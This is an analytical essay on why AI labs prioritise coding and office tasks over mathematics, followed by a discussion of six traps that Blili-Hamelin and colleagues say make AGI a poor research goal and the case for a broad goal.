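Almost any motive would make a lab enthusiastic about coding, though people on every side of the debate over the labs' motives cite that enthusiasm as evidence for their view. Businesses pay well for coding tools. AI research consists largely of writing programs and running them, so a better coding agent also helps a lab keep up with its rivals. A program can check another program, which makes coding suitable for reinforcement learning. Even a lab that only wanted to cure Alzheimer's would need software to analyse its data.

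The motives also support one another. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A lab with expenses that large can hardly pursue any goal without paying customers. Its coding tools would look the same whether their purpose was to make money or to pay for something else.

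The number of office tasks that labs buy for reinforcement learning is growing rapidly, and this is better evidence of commercial motives than anything they do in coding. A model that summarises revenue by region does very little to speed up AI research, so a lab that cared only about staying ahead would not train one unless it needed the income.

OpenAI's decision to rank mathematics below other research helps show its motives. Few customers will pay for proofs, and proofs don't keep a lab at the frontier, so a lab would put mathematics first only if it valued the results for their own sake or thought the training would improve its models in other fields.

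### Six traps

Whatever the labs' motives are, AGI may be a bad research goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six traps that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They say these traps exist throughout AI research, but that talking about AGI makes them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
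| Illusion of Consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal | Journalists and companies repeat claims about AGI without examining what the term means |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts and poor experiments produce claims that nobody can properly test | Researchers say a model has "imagination" because it links objects with their visual context |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | People treat a political or ethical choice as a purely technical one | Researchers define "universal intelligence" without discussing the values in the definition |
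| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit | Researchers chase top scores on popular tests that poorly reflect performance in real use |
| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off important decisions | A company says its system works in any environment, so nobody knows which conditions to test it in |
| Normalized Exclusion | Developers leave out communities and experts who should help choose the goals | Developers claim that AI can replace the experts in a field without consulting them |

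The Goal Lottery describes coding rather well. Pachocki says current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure. A lab therefore progresses fastest on tasks with a clear score, such as coding, and that progress attracts customers and more investment. Coding may deserve all this attention, but it would have received much of it even if it didn't.

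The complaint about vagueness applies less to the labs than the term "AGI" suggests. OpenAI's day-to-day target was a system that could carry out certain research tasks by a certain month, which is specific enough to tell whether the company met it. OpenAI's third priority, a personal AGI for everyone, is a much better example of Generality Debt, since the company can put off deciding what that AGI is for by leaving the choice to each user.

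Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and involve more people in choosing them. They also want computing power spread more evenly across approaches. Frontier labs have instead narrowed their research, at least since OpenAI began to concentrate on a few directions.

### The case for a broad goal

Supporters of AGI as a goal can answer that these traps call for better definitions. Morris and colleagues, for example, proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels of automation for self-driving cars, so that people could say which level they meant and discuss its particular risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work helps and that some version of the goal might avoid the traps. But they think people are drawn to AGI by the wish for one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many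 specific goals. They also think the term is too hyped for careful researchers to rescue.

If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is admirable, but it is even vaguer than AGI, and nearly every AI company already says it has this goal. They could reply that people know how to test whether a particular product helps its users, but that supports their call for specific goals more than it supports this broad one.

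A broad goal can also lead researchers to methods that nobody would have found by working on one application. The AI industry once bet heavily on expert systems while researchers neglected neural networks for decades, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues blame on the Goal Lottery. But expert systems were specialised tools with specific purposes, so specific goals did not protect the field from choosing the wrong method. The researchers who later scaled up language models were looking for something more general.

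The events of 2017 give some support to both sides. OpenAI had a broad goal, so it was willing to put enormous resources into a method that had no obvious product. But it noticed the method's promise partly because it was working on robots, games and language at once. If it had worked on only one of these from the start, it would have had much less reason to think scaling worked in general.

One lab can reasonably stop exploring and back the approach that looks best as long as others are trying something else, as AMI Labs and the teams building specialised science models are. But Pachocki's reason for narrowing OpenAI's research, that nothing else would keep it at the frontier, applies equally to every lab that wants to be there. If they all follow it, they will explore the same few directions, leaving fewer people to notice a better one if one exists.
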